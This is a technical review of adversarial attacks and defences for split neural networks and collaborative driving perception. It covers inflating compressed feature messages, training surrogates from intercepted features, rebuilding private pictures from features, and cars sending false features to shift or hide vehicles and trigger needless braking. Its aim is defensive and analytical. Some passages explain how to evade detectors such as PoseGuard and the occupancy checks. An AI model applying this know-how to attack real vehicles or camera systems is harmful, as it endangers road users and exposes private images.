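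The mask is vulnerable because it depends on the same probabilities that the attacker is trying to lower. If an attack makes a patch of background look improbable, the defence treats it more like an object and smooths it less. This may be one reason the defence works less well at larger budgets.

Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks adapted to the defence, both at ε = 4/255. One removed high frequencies from the gradient before each step, and the other concentrated on the object. Smoothing reduced the messages from 14.11 to 9.56 kilobytes under the first attack and from 14.05 to 9.50 under the second. Both are reductions of about 32%. The paper gives the reductions as about 68%, which is actually the share of the attacked length that remained.

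The low-frequency attack was probably not a hard test of the smoothing. It produced messages exactly as long on average as the unrestricted attack, which is odd if high frequencies make messages long. PGD under the l∞ norm normally keeps only the sign of each gradient value, which would put sharp edges back into the perturbation after the filter had removed them. Neither attack computed gradients through the smoothing, which would be the more obvious way to beat it.

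*Fast Test-Time Refinement* tested its own defence, a correction step that runs each time the codec is used, against attackers who accounted for it. In one test, the defence reduced the average compressed size from 17.97 to 11.83 bits per pixel, still about half the size of an uncompressed picture. It worked much better on one codec, where the size fell from 14.29 bits per pixel to between 1.1 and 1.3.

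Cleaning the picture also takes time. Bychkov and colleagues timed three neural networks that remove perturbations. On a data-centre GPU, the networks took 52, 173 and 307 milliseconds per picture. The pictures were larger than those in the split-network tests, but a phone would be much slower than that GPU. The worst attack in the split-network tests added only 73 milliseconds on the 1 Mbit/s link, so the defence could easily cause more delay than it prevents. Some of these networks also add artefacts, which can make the message longer.

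### Caps and fixed rates

A hard cap is simpler, because the device can count the bits before it sends them. With a cap of 13 kilobytes, no message in the example would take more than 104 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering an expensive stage from limits on the results leaving it. The cap has to be the first kind, enforced on the device, because an oversized message has already used the link by the time the server rejects it.

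The device still needs a way to handle a picture that exceeds the cap. If it drops the picture, the attacker can make the system miss a scene by pushing its encoded size over the cap, and dim light could have the same effect. Cutting off the end of the bit stream loses whatever features come last. It would usually be better to round the features more coarsely and encode them again, or to use the answer of a small network on the device. Both options reduce accuracy, but the answer arrives on time.

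A fixed rate makes every message the same length, so the attacker can't lengthen any of them. Padding every message to 13 kilobytes would use 35% more data than the average of 9.62 kilobytes for clean pictures. The device could instead adjust the rounding to fit each picture into a smaller fixed size. The attacker's added detail would then use bits needed to describe the object, which could lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their defence with a cap or a fixed rate, so it is unclear which would preserve the most accuracy under attack.

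Limiting the size of each message isn't enough if the attacker can increase the number of messages. Some devices process easy pictures themselves and send only the uncertain ones to the cloud. *GateDrain* (2026) describes an attack that alters pictures so that more of them enter the shared cloud queue, and a defence that limits how much work the cloud accepts without trying to detect the altered pictures. Limiting how much data each device can send per second would similarly protect a shared link. The camera under attack might still lose its connection to the larger network, but neighbouring cameras would stay connected.

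## What intercepted features reveal to an attacker

An attacker who only reads the features changes nothing on the link, so a size cap or an authentication tag cannot detect the attack. The attacker can use the features to train a copy of the network and prepare adversarial pictures on it, or try to rebuild the picture that the device encoded. Splitting the network adds only the first danger, but the second matters to anyone who split a network to protect privacy.

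### Training a surrogate on features

An attacker who can't inspect a network usually trains a surrogate model on its outputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, the output is at most ten scores, but the features are thousands of numbers that also reveal how the head, the first part of the network, works. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025) measured how much access to these features helps an attacker in *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*. Their attacker doesn't know either part of the network or where it is split, but can read the features and may also see the final outputs. The attacker's goal is to alter images so that the whole system misclassifies them.

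The features arrive as one long list, and the attacker first has to work out its original shape of C channels, each with R rows and W columns. Neighbouring parts of a picture tend to look alike, so neighbouring features tend to rise and fall together from one picture to the next. The attacker collects a few hundred messages and computes the covariance of each pair of positions in the list, a measure of how closely they vary together. The covariances form a pattern that repeats every W positions. The proportions of the picture then give R, and the length of the list gives C. For example, if the pictures are square, the list has 65,536 numbers and the pattern repeats every 16 positions, there are 65,536 / (16 × 16) = 256 channels. Using 512 messages sent as plain lists of numbers, Rossolini and colleagues found the right width for every network and split point they tried. If the device uses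 entropy coding, the attacker needs the codec to recover the list, and anyone with the codec probably knows the shape already.

The attacker next takes a standard network, guesses where to divide it and adds a small adapter so that its features have the recovered shape. Training minimises

α‖H(x) − Ĥ(x)‖² + βL,

where H(x) is the target's features for picture x, Ĥ(x) is the surrogate's, and L measures how far the surrogate's answer is from the target's. If the attacker can't see the target's answers, L uses the correct labels instead. The experiments gave both terms a weight of 0.5.

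On CIFAR-10, PGD attacks with an l∞ budget of 8/255 fooled the target 96% of the time when prepared on a surrogate trained with features, compared with 61% for one trained without them. Rossolini and colleagues also tested GFCS, an attack that uses a surrogate to choose which changes to try on the real system. Against a ResNet56 with an l2 budget of 1.0, training the surrogate with features raised the success rate from 69% to 96% and reduced the average number of queries in successful attacks from about 25 to 11. A surrogate that had the features but never saw the target's answers did almost as well.

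For this attack, the attacker needs both a set of pictures and the features of those pictures. The experiments used 5,000 such pictures. Someone who only intercepts the traffic of a stranger's camera gets features without the matching pictures, and would have to find a way to put their own pictures in front of the camera.

The attacker also has to guess the split point well. Without features, PGD at 8/255 had a 62% success rate against ResNet56.

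| Target divided after | Surrogate divided after block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 70 | 61 | 47 |
| Block 2 | 79 | 91 | 86 |
| Block 3 | 17 | 44 | 84 |

If the attacker guesses badly where the network is divided, using the features makes the attack weaker than it would be without them. Rossolini and colleagues suggest training several surrogates and keeping the one that is most accurate on unaltered pictures. For targets divided after block 2 or 3, this rule picks the best surrogate in the table. For a target divided after block 1, it picks the surrogate divided after block 2, which is ahead by 0.2 points, and the attack does no better than it would without features. The rule makes the same mistake with MobileNetV2. Small devices tend to run shallow heads, so 96% probably overstates the risk to them.

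How much features help also depends on how well the attack works without them. On SVHN, a version of FGSM that transfers better than PGD succeeded against the ResNet target 70% of the time without features and 73–80% of the time with them. The surrogates all started from random weights, so Rossolini and colleagues leave open whether features would help an attacker who starts from a good public network.

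### When the link is encrypted

Encryption should stop an eavesdropper from collecting features, but Rossolini and colleagues describe two ways around it. They didn't carry out either.

In one proposed attack, the head runs in a protected area of the device's processor, and the attacker exploits a side channel, such as a processor flaw that leaks a little protected data at a time. The argument is that the leak would be too slow to extract the network's parameters but could reveal the features or the encryption key. This looks doubtful for the features when the head is small. Furutanpey and colleagues' shallow encoders take up only 0.4 to 0.6 megabytes, at four bytes per parameter, while the features of 5,000 photographs would take up 48 megabytes, at 9.62 kilobytes per message. An attacker who could leak that much could steal the head much sooner. The key is a better target because it is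 only 16 or 32 bytes long. But with AES-GCM, an attacker who has the key can also send false features with valid tags, and so hardly needs a surrogate.

A more plausible route is for the attacker to sign up as a customer of a company that sells a split network as a service. Encryption doesn't stop an attacker who can read what their own device sends. The attacker also chooses the pictures, so they get the pairs of pictures and features that training requires. They can then prepare altered pictures to use against other customers. The company could make this harder by running the head in protected hardware, but it would have to do so on every customer's device.

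### A server that holds part of the network

A server doesn't need to intercept the features, because the device sends them to it. It also has the weights of its own part of the network, so it only has to replace the rest. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, studied an untrusted server that has only the intermediate layers. In their SPADV attack, the server trains a shadow model to replace the missing part, using a few unlabelled pictures that needn't follow the same distribution as the client's data. It then perturbs the intermediate output of ordinary pictures to produce adversarial versions. Fan and colleagues found that the attack needed few resources and was highly effective.

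A server that computes the final answer can return a false one, so it has little use for such an attack against its own client. The attack makes more sense if the client keeps the last layers, since the server then has to find values that lead those layers to a wrong answer. It also makes sense if the same network is used somewhere the server doesn't control.

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) showed that a server that knows only the head's architecture can recover both the client's pictures and a head that works much like the original. The server alternates between adjusting the copy's weights and adjusting a candidate picture, and needs no pictures of its own (*LightSplit*, 2026). Later attacks do not require knowledge of the architecture. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) builds a substitute head from the features that arrive during training, and SDAR (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2025)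 uses auxiliary data to train a similar copy whose features the server can decode. All three attacks aim to recover pictures, but joining a copied head to the server's own layers would also give the attacker a complete network for preparing adversarial examples. The server follows the protocol throughout, so the client sees nothing unusual.

### Why features are not an encrypted picture

Features aren't secure just because people can't read them. People can't read a compressed file without software either. A cipher depends on a secret key, and someone without the key can't decrypt a new message even after seeing thousands of others alongside their encrypted versions. The head uses no key, and the same picture normally gives the same features, while similar pictures usually give similar ones. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) argues that a neural network is a smooth function and therefore naturally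 easy to invert, and calls splitting it "security through obscurity".

An attacker who has a copy of the head H can search for a picture x̂ that produces the intercepted features z. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes the earliest version of this attack, which minimises the distance between H(x̂) and z and uses total variation to keep the picture free of speckle. An attacker who can only query the head can collect pairs of pictures and features and use them to train a decoder that reconstructs pictures from features.

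The decoder can't recover what the head discarded. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that many pictures may share the same features, so a decoder trained to minimise squared error returns roughly their average, which is blurry. Newer attacks use an image generator to fill in plausible detail. The result looks sharper, but some of the detail is invented, so a clear face in a rebuilt picture may not be the face that was in front of the camera.

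### How much of the picture comes back

*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents FIA-Flow, an attack that needs only black-box access to the head and no more than 4,096 pairs of pictures and features. One network converts the features to z₀, an approximation of the code that a public image autoencoder would produce for the original picture. A second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, computes a correction v(z₀), and the autoencoder's decoder turns z₀ + v(z₀) into a picture.

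The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 divided after each of its four groups of layers. "Recognised" is the share of rebuilt pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly. "Same object" is the share in which a vision-language model found the same main object as in the original.

| Divided after | PSNR, dB | Recognised, % | Same object, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30.01 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
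| Group 2 | 29.65 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| Group 3 | 26.29 | 69.8 | 63.4 |
| Group 4 | 20.31 | 36.8 | 18.0 |

Moving the split from the first group to the third therefore adds very little protection. Splitting at the fourth group looks much safer, partly because the attack made its correction in only one step. With five steps, the share of reconstructions showing the same object as the original rose from 18.0% to 37.3%, although PSNR fell slightly.

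ResNet-50 recognised 27.7% of the pictures rebuilt from the fourth group with only 128 pairs. The rate was 31.1% with 256 pairs and 27.7% with 1,024, so differences of a few points mean little here. So few pairs suffice because the generator had already learned from a huge collection of ordinary pictures. An attacker might need more pairs for medical scans or other pictures unlike those the generator has seen.

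These features were uncompressed, and ResNet-50's first group produces more values than the photograph has colour values, so a good reconstruction is expected. A deep bottleneck that sends only 47 bits doesn't give any decoder enough information to reconstruct a stranger's face in detail.

Good reconstructions also let a server go beyond the task that the client agreed to. Perera and colleagues rebuilt pictures from the features of five modern networks and gave them to CLIP, which had no connection to those networks. CLIP classified the rebuilt picture the same way as the original 79% to 81% of the time. A server that receives features for detecting dogs could likewise rebuild the pictures and run other recognition software on them.

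### Changing the features before sending them

Encryption can't hide the features from the server, so defences against the server alter the features themselves. The tail must still be able to use the altered features.

Testing shuffling against only a simple attack can overstate how well it protects a picture. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each one. With 196 patches, the device can send the tokens in any of about 10³⁶⁵ orders. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) found that shuffling reduced the average structural similarity (SSIM) of an ordinary decoder's reconstructions from 0.700 to 0.246, where 1 means identical pictures. But each token still carries traces of its position, so an attacker can train a small network to restore the order instead of guessing it. With that step added, reconstruction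 was about as good as without shuffling.

Leggio and colleagues propose a defence that removes position information from the head and retrains the head so that the unchanged tail gives much the same answers. They retrained the whole attack on the defended features before testing it. With a split after the fourth block of a standard vision transformer, SSIM was 0.385 and classification accuracy was 80.9%. Training the head directly against a position-guessing network lowered SSIM to 0.280, but accuracy fell to 72.2%. Their decoder had no image generator, so a stronger attack might recover more.

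Other defences train the network to hide the picture. NoPeek penalises statistical dependence between the picture and its features, and DISCO learns to suppress part of the features. Ren and colleagues tested FIA-Flow against both, using features taken after the first group of ResNet-50. The share of recognised pictures fell only from 71.3% to 62.2% with NoPeek and added noise, and to 59.0% with DISCO. *DRAG* (2025), which guides an image generator towards the intercepted features, also succeeded against both defences, even at deep layers.

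Ordinary compression can protect against reconstruction better than a purpose-built defence. Perera and colleagues trained their attack on features from ConvNeXt, a classifier with 86.4% accuracy, after applying either DISCO, the purpose-built defence, or heavy JPEG compression. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and is 0 for identical ones. The last column scores how well a separate network could find and outline objects in the rebuilt pictures.

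| Features | Change in accuracy, points | LPIPS | Object score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0.171 | 65.9 |
| DISCO | −2.0 | 0.227 | 60.2 |
| JPEG | −0.8 | 0.353 | 37.7 |

Compression reduced accuracy less and hindered the attacker more, though much of the image was still recoverable. This result covers only one setting of each method on one network, but it suggests that a designer should measure what the codec already hides before adding a defence.

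*Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that protects a chosen attribute instead of the whole picture. The method blurs the regions that reveal the attribute and trains an autoencoder to produce features like those of the blurred picture, without retraining the original network. In some settings, performance fell by about 4% on the server's task and by more than 20% on the adversary's. This is a good trade-off if the user knows which attribute to hide, but it offers no assurance that other attributes are protected.

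Adding random noise is the only one of these methods that can come with a mathematical guarantee. One version, which Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, describe, sets the variance of the noise to

σ² = Tr(JᵀJ) / (dF).

J contains the slope of every feature with respect to every pixel value, d is the number of pixel values, and F is the permitted leakage. The attacker's mean squared error should then be at least 1/F. More sensitive features get more noise, so rescaling the features can't create false security. But the bound applies only to estimates that are correct on average. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and F is 0.1, the minimum error would be 10, but always guessing plain grey gives an error of at most 1. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker with an image generator, whose guesses are biased towards what pictures usually look like.

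Noise reduces accuracy most when the head is shallow, because the features still contain so much detail that must be hidden. Deng and colleagues therefore remove detail before adding noise. Their method splits each 8-by-8-pixel block into 64 frequencies, as JPEG does, and discards the strongest low frequencies. It then trains the head to produce more similar features for different pictures and adds noise according to a related leakage measure. On CIFAR-10, keeping 54 of the 64 frequencies gave 73.29% accuracy and an attacker's error of 0.0843. Keeping 41 gave 69.05% and 0.1497, and keeping 32 gave 36.45% and 0.2337.

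Squared error overstates how well this method hides a picture. Low frequencies carry shading and broad areas of colour, so a rebuilt picture without them has a large error even if its outlines clearly show a face. The attacker also used a standard decoder with no image generator. At the main setting, removing the noise lowered the attacker's error only from 0.0843 to 0.0826, so the noise added little protection there. The defence is slow for a small device. On the researchers' server, it raised the head's processing time from 0.26 to 6.64 milliseconds per picture.

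An attacker can also reduce random noise by averaging messages from a fixed camera, if the scene doesn't change and every message has fresh noise. Thirty seconds of video at 30 frames per second gives 900 messages, and averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of 30. Reusing one noise pattern would prevent this, but a decoder trained on the device's output would learn to subtract that pattern.

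## False features sent by legitimate participants

A dishonest car in a collaborative perception group can sign false features with its own valid key, so the receivers have to check for themselves whether the features describe the real street.

Most studies of this problem use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Each car's network turns the cloud into a feature map, a grid over the ground seen from above, with a list of numbers in each cell. A receiving car rotates and shifts each incoming grid to match its own position, merges the grids and runs a detector on the result. The detector outputs a box and a confidence score for each detected object.

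### Raw data, features or detections

Cars can share data at three stages. In early fusion, they exchange raw lidar points, which takes the most bandwidth. In intermediate fusion, they exchange feature maps. In late fusion, each car runs its own detector and sends only the bounding boxes. Late fusion takes the least bandwidth but loses detail that might reveal an object no single car sees clearly.

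*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared attacks at all three stages in simulated traffic. Each scene had three to five cars, one of which was the attacker. The attacker tried either to make a nonexistent car appear at a chosen place (spoofing) or to hide a real one (removal).

| Cars share | Spoofing success, % | Removal success, % | What the attacker needs |
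|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 86.0 | 87.3 | Realistic false points and, for removal, a detector to test them on |
| Features | 90.0 | 99.3 | Full knowledge of the network |
| Detections | 98.7 | 0.3 | Only membership of the group |

Detections are the easiest to falsify, because the attacker only has to add a box to a list. Removing an object almost never works at this stage, since leaving a box out of one car's list doesn't delete it from anyone else's. The attacker can still move an object, because the receiver keeps the more confident of two overlapping boxes, and a slightly displaced box with a high score can replace the true one.

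False lidar points have to be physically possible for the sensor. Each laser pulse normally returns one point, and an object hides whatever is behind it. The attacker therefore calculates where the car's own laser beams would have hit an imaginary object and moves the points there. To hide a real car, the attacker covers it with points from a shape designed in advance so that the detector fails to detect the car.

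This method fails against shared features because the honest cars' features outweigh the false ones. The attack on features therefore starts from false points, then improves the features with one step of PGD per frame, changing only a 5 by 5 metre square. A lidar produces a new frame about every 0.1 seconds, so the attacker prepares each change from the previous frame and moves it to where the target will be. Zhang, Jin and colleagues kept the features within their normal range but did not limit the changes to a small ε, reasoning that feature values have no obvious spatial meaning for an anomaly detector to check.

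Sharing features is the option most vulnerable to removal attacks, while spoofing works best against shared detections. Sharing features instead of raw points raised the attacks' success rates by 4 and 12 percentage points. Most of the danger comes from relying on other cars' data and would exist even if they sent raw data. The attacker needs full knowledge of the network, but this requirement offers little protection because every car in the group normally has a copy.

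Researchers usually measure the damage by average precision (AP), which combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. The attacks on features lowered AP by only 2.0 and 3.9 points. A car can fail to detect the one vehicle in its path and still have nearly the same AP, so an attack that lowers AP only slightly can still be dangerous.

### The first attacks on shared features

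Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, had less control over what the victim saw. Their attacker adds a perturbation δ to its own message mᵢ, and the victim computes

Z = G(m₁, …, mᵢ + δ, …, m_N), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1.

G merges the messages from N cars and detects objects. The attacker chooses the perturbation δ to cause as many missed, false and misplaced boxes as possible. The altered feature maps looked almost the same as the originals when plotted, and random noise of the same size did not harm detection.

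A box counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box exceeded 0.7. IoU is the space two boxes share divided by the space they cover together. The table shows AP with one attacker in the group. In the last row, the network merges messages by taking the median instead of the mean.

| Cars, including the attacker | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.19 | 89.93 | 92.94 |
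| Attack | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |
| Attack, median fusion | 12.8 | 67.70 | 86.30 |

Each additional honest car weakens the attack, because the attacker's message makes up a smaller share of the mean. Using the median instead of the mean helps further once most values are honest, since one extreme value can't move it far. But the median also discards useful information, and with six cars and no attack, it reduced average precision by about 2 points.

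Adding attackers reverses the dilution. With two attackers among four cars, AP fell to 39.02 when each attacker prepared its perturbation alone and to 28.31 when the two prepared their perturbations together.

An attacker without the victim's network did much worse. In the two-car test, perturbations prepared on a surrogate reduced AP only from 82.19 to 81.31. Attacks on pictures transfer better because both networks take the same kind of input, whereas separately trained networks can represent the same scene with very different features, or perhaps with the same features in a different order. Tu and colleagues improved the attack by intercepting messages and training the surrogate until another network could hardly distinguish its features from the real ones. This reduced AP to 72.45, still far above the 7.55 achieved with the real network.

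### Small shifts that add up

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses a real car driving near the victim and makes it appear up to half a metre closer to the victim's lane. This small shift is harder to notice than dozens of false boxes.

A half-metre shift matters because the victim's software uses successive positions to estimate how the other car is moving. If the false shift grows to half a metre over 0.3 seconds, the car seems to be moving sideways at about 1.7 metres a second. Projecting that movement two seconds ahead, the software predicts that the car will move 3.3 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane. The victim then brakes for a lane change that isn't happening. The attacker can also make a car that blocks the lane appear to be outside it.

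To shift the object, the attacker simulates the lidar points that the object would produce in the false position and converts them to features. The honest cars' features still show the object in its true position, so the attacker amplifies the false features. A small network trained in advance then corrects the false features, using only information that the attacker has at the time. The whole calculation took about 36 milliseconds per frame on a server's graphics processor.

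Zhang, Zhang and Mao first tested single frames with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. They counted an attack as successful if the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with the box in the false position. On simulated traffic from OPV2V, a public dataset, the success rate was 75% to 94%, depending on the network. The measure accounts for part of this rate, because a box in the true position already overlaps a slightly shifted one. An older PGD attack that didn't improve the average overlap still had a success rate of 9% to 15%.

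Adding honest cars weakened this attack less than it had weakened Tu and colleagues' attack. Going from one honest car to three only slightly reduced the overlap with the false position, because the amplified features still outweighed the features from each honest car.

Using different networks in different cars didn't protect them either. One tested system translates each car's features into a common form so that cars with different networks can cooperate. An attack prepared on one network succeeded 87.5% of the time against a car using a different network, compared with 73.3% when both cars used the same network. The incompatibility that had obstructed Tu and colleagues' surrogate attack also prevents honest cars from cooperating. A shared feature format would remove that obstacle for attackers as well as honest cars.

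#### From a wrong position to braking

In a driving simulator, the attack caused unwarranted braking in 9 of 12 tests. The victim vehicle slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed. In 4 of the 10 tests where the attacker moved an obstacle out of the lane, the victim braked late, leaving less than 1.5 seconds before a collision instead of 2.6.

These tests show that the error can pass through tracking, prediction and planning to the brakes, but not how often this would happen on a road. With 12 tests, the true braking rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The victim was driving at just over 20 km/h, and its only partner was the attacker, so no third car could contradict the false features.

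Tests on logged traffic, where the victim couldn't react, gave lower rates. The attack made the other car's predicted path come within 3 metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of the OPV2V scenarios. On V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles, the rate was 7% to 11%. The paper also reports an average error of up to 10 metres in the predicted path, but this is close to the error the attacker planned. The typical error achieved was about 3 to 5 metres.

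### Why existing checks miss the shift

The defences that Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested look for large disagreements between cars. The table gives the share of attacks that each detected on OPV2V when set to raise a false alarm on 5% of honest cases. Random guessing would also detect 5% of attacks. PoseGuard is their own defence.

| Defence | Single frames, shifts of 0.5–2 m, % | Driving scenarios, shifts up to 0.5 m, % |
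|---|---|---|
| Occupancy check | 47–73 | 5–13 |
| Feature distance (LUCIA) | 7–10 | 5–9 |
| Feature residuals (MADE) | 8–9 | 7–8 |
| PoseGuard | 96–99 | 58–84 |

The paper's claim that existing defences detect fewer than 13% of attacks therefore applies to the small shifts in driving scenarios. The 75% to 94% success rate comes from the larger single-frame shifts, and the occupancy check detected at least about half of those.

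**Consensus among subsets.** Li and colleagues introduced ROBOSAC in 2023. The receiving car merges its own features with those from a random subset of its partners, then compares the detected boxes with those from its own sensors alone. If the two sets of boxes agree well enough, the car accepts the subset. Otherwise, it tries another. If two of five partners send false features, a random pair has a 30% chance of excluding both, but a random group of three has only a 10% chance. The method therefore needs an estimate of how many partners send false features to decide how large a subset to draw and how many times to try.

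*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for this estimate and adjusts the agreement threshold as conditions change, but it still treats the receiver's own results as correct.

ROBOSAC and MATE both compare bounding boxes, and a box that has moved by half a metre usually still matches the original. In the single-frame tests, ROBOSAC detected no more than 5% of the shifts, which is no better than chance. MATE, which updates a trust score for each car over time according to how consistent that car's detections are, also detected no more than 5%. A stricter threshold would catch more shifts but would also reject honest cars, because their clocks and position estimates differ slightly.

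**Consistency of occupied space.** In Zhang, Jin and colleagues' defence, each car sends a map that marks the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown. A car marks ground as free only if its lidar shows that nothing stands there, and marks anything hidden or too far away as unknown. The receiver adjusts the maps for movement since each car made its measurements, then looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It merges the maps, keeps its own marking where they conflict, and compares the result with the detected boxes. A box on free ground suggests spoofing, and an occupied patch without a box suggests removal.

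The attacker can send a false map too, but it will conflict with the map of any honest car that can see the same place. The defence therefore needs at least one honest car with a view of that place, and it needs most of the cars to be honest to identify the attacker by majority vote. The defence succeeded against 81% to 84% of the spoofing and removal attacks that worked. It made little difference whether the cars shared raw points, features or detections, because the defence checks the resulting boxes instead of the messages.

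The check ignores small conflicts because maps from honest participants never match perfectly. Zhang, Zhang and Mao give the limit as about 2.7 square metres in one place and 1.7 in another. A car 4 metres long that appears half a metre to one side of its true position covers at most 2 square metres of new ground, and some of that ground may be unknown. This explains why detection fell so sharply for small shifts.

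The maps can also help an attacker find a place that no honest car can see. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to choose where and when to add a false object, using the maps and features that cars share. The occupancy check's success rate against spoofing fell from 83.5% to 32.0%. Such hidden places are often far from the victim, which limits the danger, but a false object that appears from behind a parked lorry could be close.

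**Distance between feature maps.** LUCIA, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, adds up the differences between cars' features over the whole grid and gives less weight to a car whose features are far from everyone else's. A typical grid in Zhang, Zhang and Mao's tests has about 140,000 cells, and the attack changes about 50 of them. Suppose that honest cars differ by 1 unit per cell and the attack adds 10 units to each changed cell. The total then rises from 140,000 to 140,500, or less than 0.4%. In the tests, LUCIA's average trust in the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

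MADE checks how the merged features change when the receiver leaves out one car. It has the same problem when it covers the whole grid.

A trained detector might do better than a fixed distance. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts each partner's features from the receiver's own and trains a network to recognise which differences come from an attack. With a perturbation budget of 0.10, the network detected 99% of PGD attacks but only 57% of FGSM attacks and 56% of random noise, with false alarms on about 0.1% of honest messages. The training data included all five types of attack used in the test, and none was a small shift of one object, so these results are weak evidence of how well the network would detect such a shift.

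### Checking one object at a time

PoseGuard avoids the dilution by looking only at the features around objects that could affect the car's driving. It first selects objects whose predicted paths come near the car's own. For each, it compares the box from the merged features with the box from the car's own sensors. If the boxes disagree, it cuts out the part of every car's feature map that covers the object and measures the differences between those parts. In the example above, the 500 extra units are a tiny part of the total difference across the whole grid, but they would more than double the total in a patch of 400 cells.

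PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the driving attacks on OPV2V, with false alarms on 5% of honest cases. On V2X-Real, it detected only 49% to 53%. These tests skipped the first two stages, as if PoseGuard had already selected the right object. In practice, PoseGuard could also miss an attack because the two boxes seem to agree, which can happen when they are less than half a metre apart.

PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification, which an attack doesn't need in order to succeed. When Zhang, Zhang and Mao sent simulated features at their normal strength, without the correcting network, PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of the single-frame attacks. The attacks still succeeded 42% to 68% of the time. On V2X-Real, mild amplification raised the success rate only from 58% to 59% but raised PoseGuard's detection rate from 9% to 68%, so an attacker who knew about the defence would have little reason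 to amplify. The driving tests didn't include this weaker attack, so it is unclear whether it would cause braking.

A false alarm rate of 5% is also high for a check that runs on every frame. At ten frames a second, the check would raise an average of one false alarm per object every two seconds. A car could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but that would give a three-frame attack time to work. Zhang, Zhang and Mao leave open what the car should do after an alarm.

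As a defense, a car could ignore what other cars send whenever it can see an object for itself. This would defeat many small shifts, since the attack works best on nearby, visible vehicles. But the car would need to know when its own view is good enough, a problem that Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider unsolved. If it relies on itself too readily, it could lose the help it needs with partly hidden objects.

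### Several liars, or no trusted car

Defences that compare cars' features with each other can fail when several cars send false features. Suppose that any two honest cars' features are 1 unit apart, any two attackers' features are also 1 unit apart, and an honest car's features are 3 units from an attacker's. With one attacker among five cars, the attacker's average distance from the others is 3, while an honest car's is 1.5. With three attackers among the five, an attacker's average is 2 and an honest car's is 2.5, so the honest cars look more suspicious. The attackers don't need to coordinate if the same attack gives them similar features.

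*GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Where2comm. To save bandwidth, cars in this system send only the parts of their feature maps that seem most useful, such as places where the sender is confident and the receiver is not. False features in those places are therefore more likely to be sent and to receive a large weight.

Pretend Benign, the attack in their main tests, exploits this by keeping features close to normal where the receiver sees clearly and adding or hiding objects where it doesn't. With one attacker, AP (on a scale from 0 to 1, at an IoU threshold of 0.5) fell from 0.91 to 0.37, while false boxes rose only from 0.87 to 2.65 per frame. PGD reduced AP further, to 0.04, but produced about 30 false boxes per frame, which a receiver would notice much more easily.

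He and colleagues' defence gives each car a trust score based on three comparisons. It measures how far the car's features are from the group's, how much they differ in places where the receiver is uncertain, and whether their spatial pattern resembles that of the receiver's own features. The receiver then weights the car's features by this score. These are the AP results under Pretend Benign:

| Attackers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
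|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA worked best against one attacker but failed against two. GLST kept most of its accuracy even against four attackers. That test used OPV2V, which has at most seven cars in a frame, so at most three cars were honest, including the receiver.

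GLST requires the receiver to be honest. Although the paper sometimes calls the attackers coordinated, each one prepared its features independently. They also aimed only to cause detection errors, not to raise their trust scores. Attackers who planned together and took the defence into account would be a harder test.

The receiver's own data may also be false, for example if someone shines a laser into its lidar. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore use the previous frame as the reference instead of any car. They match the boxes in two successive frames and compute

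similarity = matched pairs / (boxes in frame 1 + boxes in frame 2 − matched pairs).

If each frame has ten boxes and nine of them match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. Similarity averaged about 0.8 for frames without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 for attacked frames.

When the similarity drops, the method divides the cars into two groups, merges the features within each group and compares both results with the last good frame. It records how often each car belongs to a group that passes. If the division is random and there are k liars, a group has no liars with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. The method can therefore estimate k from the share of checks that pass, η:

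k ≈ log₂(1/η).

If a quarter of the checks pass, for example, two cars are probably sending false features. The method then puts the most suspicious cars in the same group, so that the other group is more likely to pass, and repeats this until the estimate stabilizes.

With five cars, this method took an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC, and identified every car sending false features within about four frames. It is much slower in larger groups, taking about 100 frames with 15 cars and up to 500 with 20, or about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

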